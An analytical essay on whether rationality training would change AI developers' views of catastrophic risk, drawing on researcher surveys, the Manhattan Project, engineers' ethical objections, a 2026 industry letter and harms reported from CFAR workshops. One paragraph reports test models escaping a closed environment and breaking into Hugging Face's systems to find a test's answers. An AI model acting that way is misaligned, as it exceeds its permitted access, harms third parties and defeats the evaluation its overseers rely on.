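Surveys find considerable concern among AI researchers, although the proposal assumes that AI developers underestimate the danger. In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, it asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group asked about such outcomes in four ways, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

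The median researcher was therefore more worried than the median superforecaster. If a course taught her to think exactly as the median superforecaster did in 2022, her estimate would fall from 5% to about 0.4%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers' estimates also included a permanent loss of power without extinction. But anyone who treats superforecasters as models of good reasoning has to accept that imitating them could make many AI researchers less worried.

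These surveys cover people who publish research, and the engineers and managers who decide what a company releases may think differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry, too few to be sure that they differ from academics. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many apparently think both that the danger is overstated and that their colleagues should take it seriously.

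### Missing information or faulty reasoning

Someone may be unconcerned about AI because she has never heard the main arguments, because she judged them badly, or because she judged them well and found them weak. A reading list would address the first reason, and a reasoning course would address the second.

Many researchers do lack the information. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Respondents who knew the concepts were also somewhat more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of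 the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the terms and are much more worried than the rest, and their answers alone could produce much of this correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about conventional machine learning.

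Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned each person one of four short readings: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress, or a news article that did not mention catastrophe. None of them had a clear effect on people's views. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. By the earlier formula, a comparison of two groups that size could reliably detect a difference only if it was at least about 0.84 standard deviations, or somewhat less after allowing for people's first answers. The readings also took less than five minutes, which makes them a weak test of whether information changes minds.

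Conversation may have a larger effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the main arguments for AI risk and asked what they thought. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% of AI alignment. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

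This is a remarkable result for a single conversation, but there was no comparison group, and the researchers were reporting on themselves to people who had shown an interest in their answers. A "lasting effect" could also include becoming more sceptical. The clearest changes were among people who had thought little about the subject. Of the 30 who said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, nine eventually gave a date, though four of those dates were more than 200 years away.

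Kestin and Soares found the same pattern at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. The 89 people who completed surveys before and after had chosen to attend and were already very worried. Their median estimate of the risk if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%.

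| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall in the last row could easily be chance, because there were only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their answers. The rest of the table fits the explanation that people were responding to new information, since those who had heard the arguments before had less to learn. It fits equally well with the effect of a persuasive speaker, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who ran the survey.

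The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between greater confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. But the added confidence may be poorly calibrated. The experts on this question have argued for months without agreeing, and hearing about an hour of the debate gives a newcomer little reason to become surer of her answer.

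A trainer could separate the effects of information and reasoning by randomly dividing developers into four groups. One would study the arguments about AI risk from both sides, another would take a reasoning course that never mentioned AI, a third would do both, and the last would do neither. If only the two groups that studied the arguments changed their estimates of the risk, the change would be due to new information rather than the reasoning course. The workshops that MIRI and CFAR ran for computer scientists taught the arguments and reasoning together, so even a careful follow-up of the participants could not have separated their effects.

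### Whether skill protects against motivated reasoning

Some developers know the arguments and still have a reason to reject them, because accepting them would mean their work is dangerous. Reasoning skill would help if skilled people were better at noticing such motives in themselves. In two studies of the bias blind spot published in 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich asked people how likely they and others were to make various classic errors of judgement. Most people thought others were more likely to make them, and this blind spot was, if anything, larger in the more intelligent participants. Those without it were no better at avoiding the errors.

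*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic, reports the best-known experiment on skill and motive. They gave about 1,100 American adults the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. This is easy to miss because 223 is by far the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice it.

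Other participants were told that the same numbers showed whether crime had risen or fallen after some cities banned concealed handguns. Their answers depended on their politics. People with strong numerical skills were much more likely to work out the right answer when it suited their side than when it did not, and this gap was smaller among people with weaker skills. The more skilled participants seem to have used their ability mainly when their first impression was unwelcome.

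Later work has cast doubt on the finding that skill with numbers makes motivated reasoning worse. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. But they also found no sign that skill protects people from it. If motivated reasoning is about as strong at every level of ability, making someone better with numbers will not make them fairer to conclusions they dislike.

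It is also hard to prove that motives are responsible. Someone with good reason to believe that gun bans reduce crime should look harder at a result suggesting the opposite, but this can look like wishful thinking to an observer. None of these studies involved AI developers, and they compared people of different ability instead of training anyone. A course aimed directly at bias may reduce it more than general intelligence does, as the debiasing game in the Pittsburgh experiments did.

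### What a trainer can expect

A person's estimate of a risk should equal the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and is waiting for the answer to a crux. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be reassuring, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it will not, which would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%, the same as her current estimate. If the average were higher, she would already have grounds to raise her estimate. Likewise, a developer who expects a course to leave her more worried should become more worried now.

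A trainer may know something that a developer doesn't, so he can sometimes predict whether training will make her more or less worried about AI. His prediction rests either on his own view of AI or on evidence that she makes a particular kind of mistake, and the evidence is a better basis for a course. If a team has finished its last ten safety reviews late, he can reasonably expect training on the planning fallacy to make it less optimistic about the next one. If its members' fears come mostly from films, he can expect training to make them less worried.

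Training has its best record in reducing overconfidence, and correcting that error moves people in different directions. One crude correction is to replace the odds a person gives with their square root. This moves someone who puts the risk at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, to about 9%, and someone at 99% to about 91%. Far more AI researchers give low figures than very high ones, so the correction would raise the average estimate, which is probably the best argument for expecting training to increase concern. But it pulls everyone towards 50%, even though most disasters that people can imagine never happen. A more careful correction would pull estimates towards the rate at which similar disasters occur, but the two groups in the adversarial collaboration could not agree on which cases were similar.

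A trainer can therefore expect some students to become more worried and others less, but has no good reason to predict the average change for a group whose errors nobody has measured. This makes greater concern a poor measure of a course's success. A frightening film could also raise concern without improving anyone's reasoning. Judged by increased concern, the Harvard event was highly effective with newcomers, although it taught no one to reason, and the 80 hours that the sceptical superforecasters spent on the opposing arguments achieved almost nothing.

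A better test would check whether students respond equally well to good and bad news. Suppose they all start with a 10% estimate of the risk that a system will cause serious damage. The trainer gives a random half of them a worrying test result that is three times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. The others get a reassuring result that is three times as likely if the system is safe. The first group should raise their estimates to 25%, and the second should lower theirs to about 3.6%. Developers with a motive to dismiss the danger would probably move too little after the worrying result, and those with a motive to believe in it would move too little after the reassuring one. The trainer could score both kinds of error without knowing how dangerous AI is.

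## Can a developer who changes their mind change the project?

A developer who decides that her project is too dangerous still has to act on that decision. The physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bombs, faced this problem in late 1944. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first, but by the end of that year it was clear that Germany would not.

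### Two physicists at Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, already had doubts. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. He resigned when he learned that they had given up, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

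Richard Feynman, a young American physicist, stayed on the Manhattan Project. In an interview the BBC broadcast in 1981, he said he had joined because of the danger from Germany but "simply didn't think" about whether to continue once Germany was defeated, which he called immoral.

Rationality training might have helped Feynman. He had a clear reason for joining, and it depended on Germany still being in the war, which everyone at Los Alamos could easily track. A plan such as "if Germany is defeated, I will decide again whether to stay" would have made him reconsider, though he might still have stayed because the war with Japan was not over.

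It would have done less for some of Rotblat's colleagues. When he asked others why they had carried on after the German threat had gone, they most often said that they were curious whether their calculations were right, and that they would join the debate about using the bomb after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

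A rationality course could have led scientists to question the plan to wait until after the test, because they have less influence over a weapon once it works. It could also have helped them estimate how many people the bomb would save or kill. But the scientists who feared for their careers had already reached Rotblat's conclusion, and those without scruples may have been reasoning well about what they cared about.

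Better reasoning wouldn't have given Rotblat more influence either. When he asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a file accusing him of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore couldn't take his departure as a reason to reconsider, and the project went on without him.

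Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation. If the one scientist who left was unsure what he would do, trainers should be cautious about predicting what their students will do under the same pressure.

### What software engineers did about their concerns

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them. Their cases show how much the outcome depended on what the engineer wanted to change:

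| Concern | What the engineer did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An error in simulations of construction cranes | Reported it | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A rushed update to hospital software | Told the manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not do it | Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary |
| Software that identifies people from their faces | Argued that the team was too small and should build something easier | The team switched to checking whether two pictures show the same person |
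| An app that tracked employees' locations | Proposed turning off tracking when they left the work site | His manager shared the concern but said the fix was too much work |
| Rounded map coordinates that could wrongly deny people insurance | Proposed a "check further" result for borderline cases | The client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit |
| A company that made payday loans | Saw no point in objecting | The company carried on |

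The crane engineer asked his company for something it already wanted. The engineer at the payday lender said that raising his concern would have amounted to asking the founders to close the business. An AI developer who finds a flaw in a safeguard is in much the same position as the crane engineer, while one who concludes that nobody should build the system is closer to the engineer at the lender. The people who proposed rationality training mostly had the second kind of conclusion in mind.

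The engineer working on faces was worried about surveillance and bias, but he persuaded his managers to change the project by talking about staffing. That was a sensible way to persuade them, and the instrumental half of rationality training might help more developers choose their arguments this well. His managers may not have become more concerned about surveillance, though, and with a bigger team they might have built the original version.

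Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns to report, so their study can't show how common any of these outcomes is. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time, and many were contractors. Engineers at a leading AI company might be harder to replace but might also have more to lose.

A broader survey suggests that many developers change their minds too late. Researchers in Oslo found that over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Most also said they would turn a blind eye if their employer put them in a compromising position. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, concludes that they have some authority to intervene in the systems they work on but often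 do not realise how many ethical decisions they make. Training could help them notice these decisions while they still have a choice.

### Ethics staff and the launch date

Some technology companies employ people to raise such concerns. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on making AI products more responsible. Unlike a developer who has just taken a course, they knew the subject well and had a mandate to apply it, but they still struggled to change products.

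Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates. Product teams were usually friendly but often said they had no time before the launch. An engineer who had moved into ethics work said sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a product. Several interviewees had more success when they joined a project early, because its designers could still change direction. More often, teams consulted them after training a model and shortly before releasing it.

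Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and harm was hard to express in the same terms. One intern's job was to find evidence that a harmful feature would cost his company more money than restricting it would, but he never saw evidence strong enough. This standard is even harder to meet for a disaster that has never happened. A developer could carefully estimate the risk at 18%, as the team did in the invented release decision, and still have no proof that her managers would accept.

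The staff relied on personal relationships because few had the authority to demand a change. Reorganisations kept breaking those relationships, and one intern had three bosses in three months. A man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a product just before its launch, and he had no protection if he did.

Those who agreed to be interviewed may have been more frustrated than most, since Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their employer. Only one of the six who replied had. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some people with the power to change a product never hear from their company's responsible AI staff.

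### Pay, shares and visas

When Widder and colleagues asked what made it harder to act, one respondent wrote "Money." Others mentioned children, medical conditions and high prices. People found it easier to act if they had savings, no dependants or, in one case, a parent's life insurance payment. Immigrants on employer-sponsored visas also risked having to leave the country if they lost their job and didn't find another one quickly.

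Shares can make leaving even more expensive. Suppose an AI company promises an engineer $2 million in shares, a quarter of them at the end of each of her first four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $1.5 million. If she thinks her resignation has a 2% chance of delaying an unsafe release, that works out to $75 million per expected delay. She could reasonably decide to stay and object first. The value of the shares she keeps depends on the company's success, so she also has a reason to hope that the risk is low.

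Training cannot remove these costs, but it might help people judge them accurately. One engineer told Widder and colleagues that people with families or medical conditions can talk themselves into believing they have no choice. Sometimes they are right, but a developer with two years' savings and several job offers may be saying the same thing to avoid a decision. Before she has anything to object to, she could work out how long she can live without a salary, and save more if the answer worries her.

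Objecting can also leave developers afraid and isolated. Some of the engineers described anxiety and depression after objecting, and one had been so distressed by what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. A friendly workplace did not always help, because some people found it harder to confront a boss they liked. Others felt better after finding colleagues who shared their concerns. A course that trained several people from the same team might help them find such colleagues, even if it taught them nothing about probability.

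Legal agreements can keep people quiet too. In a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risk. Like Rotblat, a developer bound by such an agreement could leave but couldn't explain why.

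### Why a worried company might carry on

Even the head of a company may feel unable to slow down while rivals keep going. Suppose two companies are racing to build the same kind of AI. If both race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them $100 billion. If one slows down, the chance falls to 6%, and if both do, it falls to 2%. A company that slows down alone reduces its own average loss by $4 billion but loses $6 billion of business to its rival, so both will keep racing. If both slowed down, each would reduce its average loss by $8 billion without losing business to the other.

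This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Both could estimate the risk perfectly and still race. Training would change the outcome only if it led them to see that the risk was much higher than they had thought. If all three probabilities were three times as high, slowing down alone would save a company $12 billion on average and cost it $6 billion, so it would slow down without waiting for its rival. If their errors were smaller, the companies would need an agreement to slow down that each could check the other was keeping.

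### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies made this argument publicly by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It also says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and governance needed to control the pace of AI progress.

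Many of the signatories had more power than the engineers in Widder's study. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on 28 July, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta.

Signing the letter was not necessarily an act of dissent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Anthropic also welcomed the letter. Yet 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signatories, signed anonymously, so some may have expected trouble from employers or colleagues.

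The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models had been taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Altman linked the incident to long-term questions about how companies should handle the new rate of progress.

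The letter does not mention the incident, and the timing alone can't show that one led to the other. The signatories gave several reasons for signing in their comments. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of testing what AI systems can do. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist there, kept being surprised no matter how often she updated her predictions. Dawn Song of Meta cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued that nobody was willing to stop alone.

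None of these four credited a course in reasoning. Short public comments are weak evidence that training played no part, because few people would think to mention a workshop they attended years earlier, and some signatories may well have taken one. But the reasons the four gave were mostly new facts about AI. Test results and a real break-in provide some of the feedback that developers lack when they try to estimate the risk of a disaster. Chan's comment also describes a forecaster noticing that her errors keep going in the same direction, which a rationality trainer would recognise.

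The signatories reached different conclusions. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped the rules would not become excessive. The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the careful wording allowed people to sign without accepting a particular view of the risks or wanting a slowdown now. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the signer thinks AI is.

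The letter signed by staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta did not commit anyone to changing a project. Shantanu Jain, an engineer at OpenAI, commented in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* that companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as they can, even if humanity would benefit from a slower pace. That may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for executives who would rather not slow down. Executives could show that competition was the real obstacle by making a conditional promise, such as delaying a certain kind of training run if two named rivals agreed to do the same and let inspectors check. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such arrangements voluntarily before the government became involved.

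### "Someone else would do it"

An engineer may make the same argument about herself, that if she refuses, her employer will give the work to someone else, and sometimes she will be right. One of Widder's respondents turned down a contract for ethical reasons, and the company hired another person. The respondent later thought he might have done more good by accepting the work and doing it badly. Widder and colleagues also mention Palantir, a data analysis company that kept its contract with US immigration authorities even though, according to its chief executive, some of his favourite employees had left over it.

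But replacing people takes time, and the replacement may not be as good. The engineer who objected to tracking employees resigned after his manager rejected his fix, and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. Another man left a consulting firm that was building a model to find people likely to take on debts they could not afford. He was the only one on the project with serious programming skills, and he doubted the others could finish it.

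A company would also find it much harder to replace many people at once. Suppose 20 engineers on a team of 30 privately think that the system is unsafe. The company could replace any one of them, and if each says nothing for that reason, the work continues. But the company could not replace all 20 in time for the launch. One interviewee told Widder and colleagues that managers might pause a project if they thought they were about to lose a large share of their staff. The engineers need to find out that they agree, which they could do by anonymously polling everyone on the team for an estimate of the risk.

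Some people say they might as well continue because someone else would replace them, and also that they should stay because they make the project safer. Both can be true if a replacement would write the same code but care less about safety. A developer who believes this can test it by writing down the changes she expects to make to the project in the next six months. If she has made none by then, she has less reason to think her presence makes a difference.

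Engineers may lose the power they have now. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, a company could give much of the work to an AI system when an engineer refuses to do it, so the claim that "someone else would do it" will become more accurate.

### Training managers or engineers

Managers are the obvious people to train if they can stop a project and engineers can usually only object or leave. As an invented example, suppose a course persuades one person in ten that a project should wait, and that a persuaded manager succeeds in delaying it half the time and a persuaded engineer 2% of the time. Training four managers would then produce an average of 0.2 delays, the same as training 100 engineers. The difference in power would have to be much smaller for training engineers to be the better way to get a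 project delayed.

But managers may be harder to persuade. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. A premortem might have helped him imagine what he was missing, but companies reward managers for launching products, so managers have more reason than most to find the risk acceptable.

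Managers also depend on engineers for information. An engineer who notices a strange test result and reports it may do more for safety than one who demands that the company cancel the system, and she doesn't need anyone's permission to investigate the result. If managers alone take the course, they might ask good questions but put them to engineers who haven't noticed the problem. It would make sense to train the people who run the tests together with the manager who decides on the release, using results from their own system.

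The managers would still answer to executives and investors, and the executives who signed the letter wrote that competition limited them too. A change in a manager's incentives could therefore matter more than a change in her reasoning. One of the ethics workers said it would have changed everything if his chief executive had made ethics or fairness one of the company's main measures of success. A few interviewees worked at companies that had begun to require an assessment at the start of each project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. Like the review at Stanford, these requirements give a worried engineer a ready-made occasion to speak.

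### Who is left when people leave

If the most worried developers resign, those who remain may be less cautious. Suppose a team of 20 includes six people who are seriously worried, and managers take notice only when at least five object together. Two of the six leave and are replaced. If only one in ten recruits is worried, the team will have about four worried members, too few to get the managers' attention. A course that persuaded the two to leave would have made the project less safe, even though both had learned a skill, reached a new conclusion and acted on it.

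Worried people may also avoid such companies from the start. Some of Widder's respondents turned down jobs or ignored advertisements on ethical grounds, and one considered moving to another state because so many local employers did military work. This would leave the companies with fewer cautious applicants. None of the studies measured how a team's attitudes changed after people left, so they don't show how large the effect is.

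Staying has its own risks. One engineer suggested rising into management and changing the company from there, but thought that anyone who tried would have to compromise their ideals heavily on the way up. A developer who stays for ten years to gain influence may by then agree with the people she meant to influence.

People who leave can also be useful elsewhere. Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. He helped organise a travelling exhibition about atomic energy and took part in the Pugwash Conferences, where he met former Manhattan Project colleagues who had come to share his concerns. He could now discuss with them why he had left in 1944, which he had not been able to tell them at the time.

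## Can rationality training do harm?

CFAR's staff and former participants describe worse outcomes than spending a few days on a course and learning nothing. Some people could no longer rest or enjoy their friends, some instructors cared more about other aims than about the participants, and one former participant went home and began studying how to make AI more capable. Nearly all of this evidence is personal testimony, which can show that a harm occurs but not how often.

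### Distress and disorientation

In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) draws on 12 years of conversations with "small hundreds" of people who were starting to believe that AI might transform or end human life. She guesses that coming to believe this often disrupts people's common sense and values more than losing a childhood religion does. Some wondered whether they could still buy a cup of cocoa when the money might help save the world. Others went to the beach with friends because it was on their to-do list, and found the conversation meaningless. Some concluded that a near-stranger at an AI safety organisation must know better than they did what to do with their careers.

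The comparison with religion explains part of this. Someone who has always thought that God is the reason to care about her friends may doubt for a while, after losing her faith, whether she should care about them. There are plenty of other reasons, but she has never needed them. Similarly, a person who is honest because it makes daily life go better may wonder whether honesty still matters when humanity's survival is at stake. Salamon thinks many of the reasons for honesty become stronger when the stakes are high. An AI developer who decided that they become weaker might hide a test result from her colleagues because she believed it would benefit the world.

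Simple arithmetic can also lead people into this state. Suppose a developer believes that each hour of her work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten billion. With 8 billion people alive, an hour saves 0.8 lives on average, so taking a four-hour evening off would lead to about three more deaths. She can't measure an effect that small, so her figure is a guess, and her calculation leaves out the mistakes she will make when she is exhausted. A good course would teach her to multiply a small probability by a large loss, as she did here, so it should also teach her to recognize when the answer is worthless.

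Salamon thinks the teaching itself did some of the damage. People come to the training with habits that protect them from nonsense and rash decisions, which she calls an "epistemic immune system". They say "I don't know" when they lack solid evidence, avoid people and ideas that seem unpleasant to them, and do things because their job requires it. These habits can stop someone from thinking about AI risk at all, so instructors were tempted to weaken them. One CFAR class taught people to name the result they wanted instead of saying "I have to do it because it's my job". An engineer who learned this might be more willing to refuse a harmful order, but might also skip a tedious safety check because she couldn't name a disaster it had prevented. Salamon guesses that the damage was "strategically significant" but not "utterly overwhelming".

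In a follow-up comment, *Examples of some common ways that people sometimes find Singularity scenarios disorienting*, Salamon adds that each of these confusions affects only a minority of people, and that people often get over them. Ben Pace, who replied to her, had problems of this kind and got over them. For about six months at university, he began meetings with friends by listing 10 to 15 topics and working out which would be the most useful to discuss. This put many of them off. He calls these problems transitional and says that the ideas of CFAR and its wider community made his life much better overall.

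Two other replies are less reassuring. Kaj Sotala recognised most of the disruptions in himself but traced them to an older sense of guilt and worthlessness, which had produced the same thoughts when a suicidal friend turned to him for help. He suspects that people with such feelings are especially drawn to a system that promises the correct way to think and act. If so, a course will attract the people it is most likely to hurt. A reader called rosehadshar had once taken on work she disliked because she felt she ought to, and had recovered. When she then tried to take her work more seriously, she knew the risk and still made herself unhappy and exhausted. A warning on the first morning of a course may therefore give little protection. All three were still part of the community when they wrote, and people who had left in distress would have been less likely to reply.

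The most serious reported harm is mania or psychosis, in which a person may lose track of what is real. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Salamon (2025) writes that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR's longer events, and that she knew of two who had a full episode during a workshop or shortly afterwards. Both may have had milder episodes before, and one had taken cannabis supplied by another participant. For comparison, she knew of one episode among people who had signed up but not yet attended.

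Three cases are too few to settle whether the workshops were responsible. If people waited 60 days on average before their workshop, and the workshop and its aftermath lasted 12 days, that second period would make up a sixth of the total time but contain two of the three episodes. At least two of the three would fall there by chance about 7% of the time. CFAR may also have missed cases in either period. Salamon points out that meditation retreats and other intensive courses sometimes set off such episodes too. One reader replied that a course in telling what is true should, if anything, protect people from psychosis, and that organisers should treat every case as a reason to stop and investigate.

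### What instructors wanted from participants

In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon describes her main complaint about the old workshops as "trying to do something 'to' our guests". Many participants came because they wanted CFAR to make them more rational so that they could do more good, and some staff wanted them there for the same reason. She thinks the instructors claimed more authority than they had earned. A participant who expects an expert to improve her is less likely to object when the expert is wrong.

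The workshops that CFAR and MIRI ran for computer scientists put people in an especially awkward position because they were also part of MIRI's hiring process. A former staff member, commenting on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, recalls that about a quarter of the programme was "circling", a group exercise in talking openly about feelings. He says staff would spend days in deeply personal conversations with someone, then decide fairly quickly in a meeting that the person wasn't good enough. He admits this could feel callous but knows of no participant whom staff exploited or treated badly. He thinks the few who were unhappy mostly felt they had wasted their time.

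Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, disagrees about the workshops in general. He worked there for three years, until 2019, and wrote under the same announcement that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending the new ones. He thinks the retreats make people vulnerable because they spend days questioning their goals and habits, away from home and among instructors with higher status. He says he saw some staff put their own agendas, often undisclosed, ahead of participants' interests. For more than 95% of participants, he says, this wasn't a problem, but the rest might meet an instructor who saw a way to use them.

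Salamon denies this. She says that she and her colleagues felt a duty of care throughout, and that she generally told participants when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. But she admits she harmed people by probing parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. Most of them were not ordinary workshop participants, and many were desperate to matter to AI safety. Some felt that their lives would be worthless if they lost their jobs at CFAR or MIRI.

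Outsiders can't tell who is right, because Sabien gave no specific incidents, citing constraints on what he could share. One reader objected that nobody can answer an accusation without details. Another said that Sabien had been unhappy as an employee, which may have made his judgement better or worse. But Sabien is right that happy participants are poor evidence against his claim, which already implies that nearly everyone was happy. Telling participants about an agenda may not protect them much. As one commenter noted, people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased, but others trust them more.

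CFAR says its instructors now work only part-time and aim to treat participants as fellow hobbyists with ideas of their own, and that Salamon no longer teaches in what she calls "emergency mode" about AI. CFAR advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, bans recreational drugs, and offers a refund to anyone who is dissatisfied two weeks after returning home.

In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon says the problem of power over participants "looks solved". Her evidence is that the instructors felt relaxed at the November 2025 workshop, and that participants gave their highest ratings to an exercise in which they took turns directing a partner's help. Similar exercises had once left many people feeling hurried or attacked. This is a good sign, but even if the workshops still mistreated one participant in 20, there would be about a 28% chance that nobody in a group of 25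 was mistreated. Sabien adds that he has heard Salamon say before that she had understood and fixed the problem.

### Deference and the Zizians

A manipulative leader can more easily control people who have learned to defer to impressive thinkers and override their own distaste. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in the rationalist community, the network of people around Yudkowsky's writings and organisations such as CFAR. Some seem to have harmed nobody, while others left members traumatised. The best known are the Zizians, a loose group that Asterisk describes as "linked to six violent deaths".

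Journalists' use of the word "linked" does not establish guilt, and neither does an arrest or a charge. A conviction would apply only to the person convicted. Criminal courts also decide who committed an act, not whether a workshop or an online forum led to it. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) reports that the community's forums and events appeared to give purpose to Ziz and about half a dozen close followers, but they might have found it in another movement. Yudkowsky has suggested that the early community made a point of tolerating odd people, and that a few of those it attracted turned out to be seriously disturbed.

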